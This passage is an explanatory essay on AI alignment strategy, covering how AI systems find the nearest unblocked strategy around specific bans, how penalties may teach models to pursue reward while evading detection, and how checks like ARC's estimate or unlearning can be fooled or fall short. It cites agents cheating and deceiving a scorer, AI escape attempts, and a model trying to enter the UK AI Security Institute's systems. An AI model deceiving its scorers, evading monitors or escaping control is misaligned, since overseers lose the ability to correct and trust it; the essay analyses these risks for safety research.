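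A rule that covers a whole kind of plan does much better than one that names a single plan. One ban on giving people drugs might remove 30 of the 40 plans, just as one design change in Firefox defeated a series of escape attempts by an AI model. Developers would still have to deal with the other ten. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests that an AI might learn the general rule from examples of specific bans. A person told not to break several particular vases soon understands that vases matter. But the AI might instead learn to manipulate whoever issues the bans. One reader of the post doubted that the problem was so severe in practice, since the people who correct today's chatbots know their systems well enough to write fairly general rules.

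There is some evidence of the pattern. A comment under the same post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, describes Eurisko, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame. The rules changed several times to block its strategy, and each time it found a similar one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face behaved similarly. They expected a scorer to reject answers they got by cheating, so they looked for a way to deceive it.

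Christiano worries that the same thing could happen to a model's motives. Developers penalise bad behaviour in training to remove the motive behind it. The model might instead learn to pursue its reward while avoiding detection, which would be the motive closest to its original one that the penalties don't discourage. If developers detect this and retrain the model, they give it a reason to prevent the next detection. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that evidence from the last few years has only made this failure look more likely.

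Limiting has a similar problem. A model that is good at explaining the world will tend to work out that a shutdown button exists, because the button is part of the world. Nobody knows how to divide up a general intelligence's thinking so that it never considers certain subjects. Unlearning is one of the few practical attempts to keep a model away from a subject, and Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that it often leaves the knowledge recoverable. Arbital therefore calls carrying out the non-adversarial principle a major open problem.

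### What each answer needs from the other

Christiano's approach works much better if the AI isn't looking for its own failures. If a system behaves catastrophically on one random input in a trillion and handles ten million inputs a day, it will meet a bad one about every 270 years, provided nobody is searching for them. But if the model is searching, and is a million times as likely as chance to hit on a bad input, it will find about ten a day. To get back to 270 years, the developers would need to make bad inputs another million times as rare, and make them rarer still whenever a more capable model improved the search.

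The non-adversarial principle requires a way to tell whether a model is running a harmful search. Good behaviour in tests can't settle this, because a model whose goals depended on wide use would behave just as well. An estimate like ARC's might settle it if it could show how often a model would start to plan against its developers in situations they hadn't tested. Reading neurons is a more modest option, but it is available now. Shone and Dunlap found that it helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours trained into a model.

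Any such check has to be hard to fool. If developers train a model to lower ARC's estimate, the training algorithm will favour any change that lowers it, including changes that exploit errors in the estimate. This is the same pressure that makes reward models unreliable. It remains even if the AI isn't trying to deceive its developers, so they would still want the estimate's errors to be extremely hard to find.

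Outsiders are another reason to keep both approaches. Even a perfectly well-meaning model would have users who try to trick it, and no choice of goals for the model would stop them from searching for bad inputs. Making those inputs rare is the appropriate defence against these users, and attackers who have to spend their own resources on each attempt may well give up.

Barriers then protect against mistakes in everything else, but the non-adversarial principle also affects how developers should respond when a barrier stops something. In ordinary security, a defender who blocks an attack has succeeded and can move on. If a barrier stops an AI from escaping, some assumption about the AI's goals was wrong, and its developers need to find out which one. Training the model until the alarm stops could teach it to try something the alarm doesn't cover. When a model tried to get into the UK AI Security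 Institute's own systems during a faulty test, the alarm worked, but the Institute still had to ask why the model had tried.
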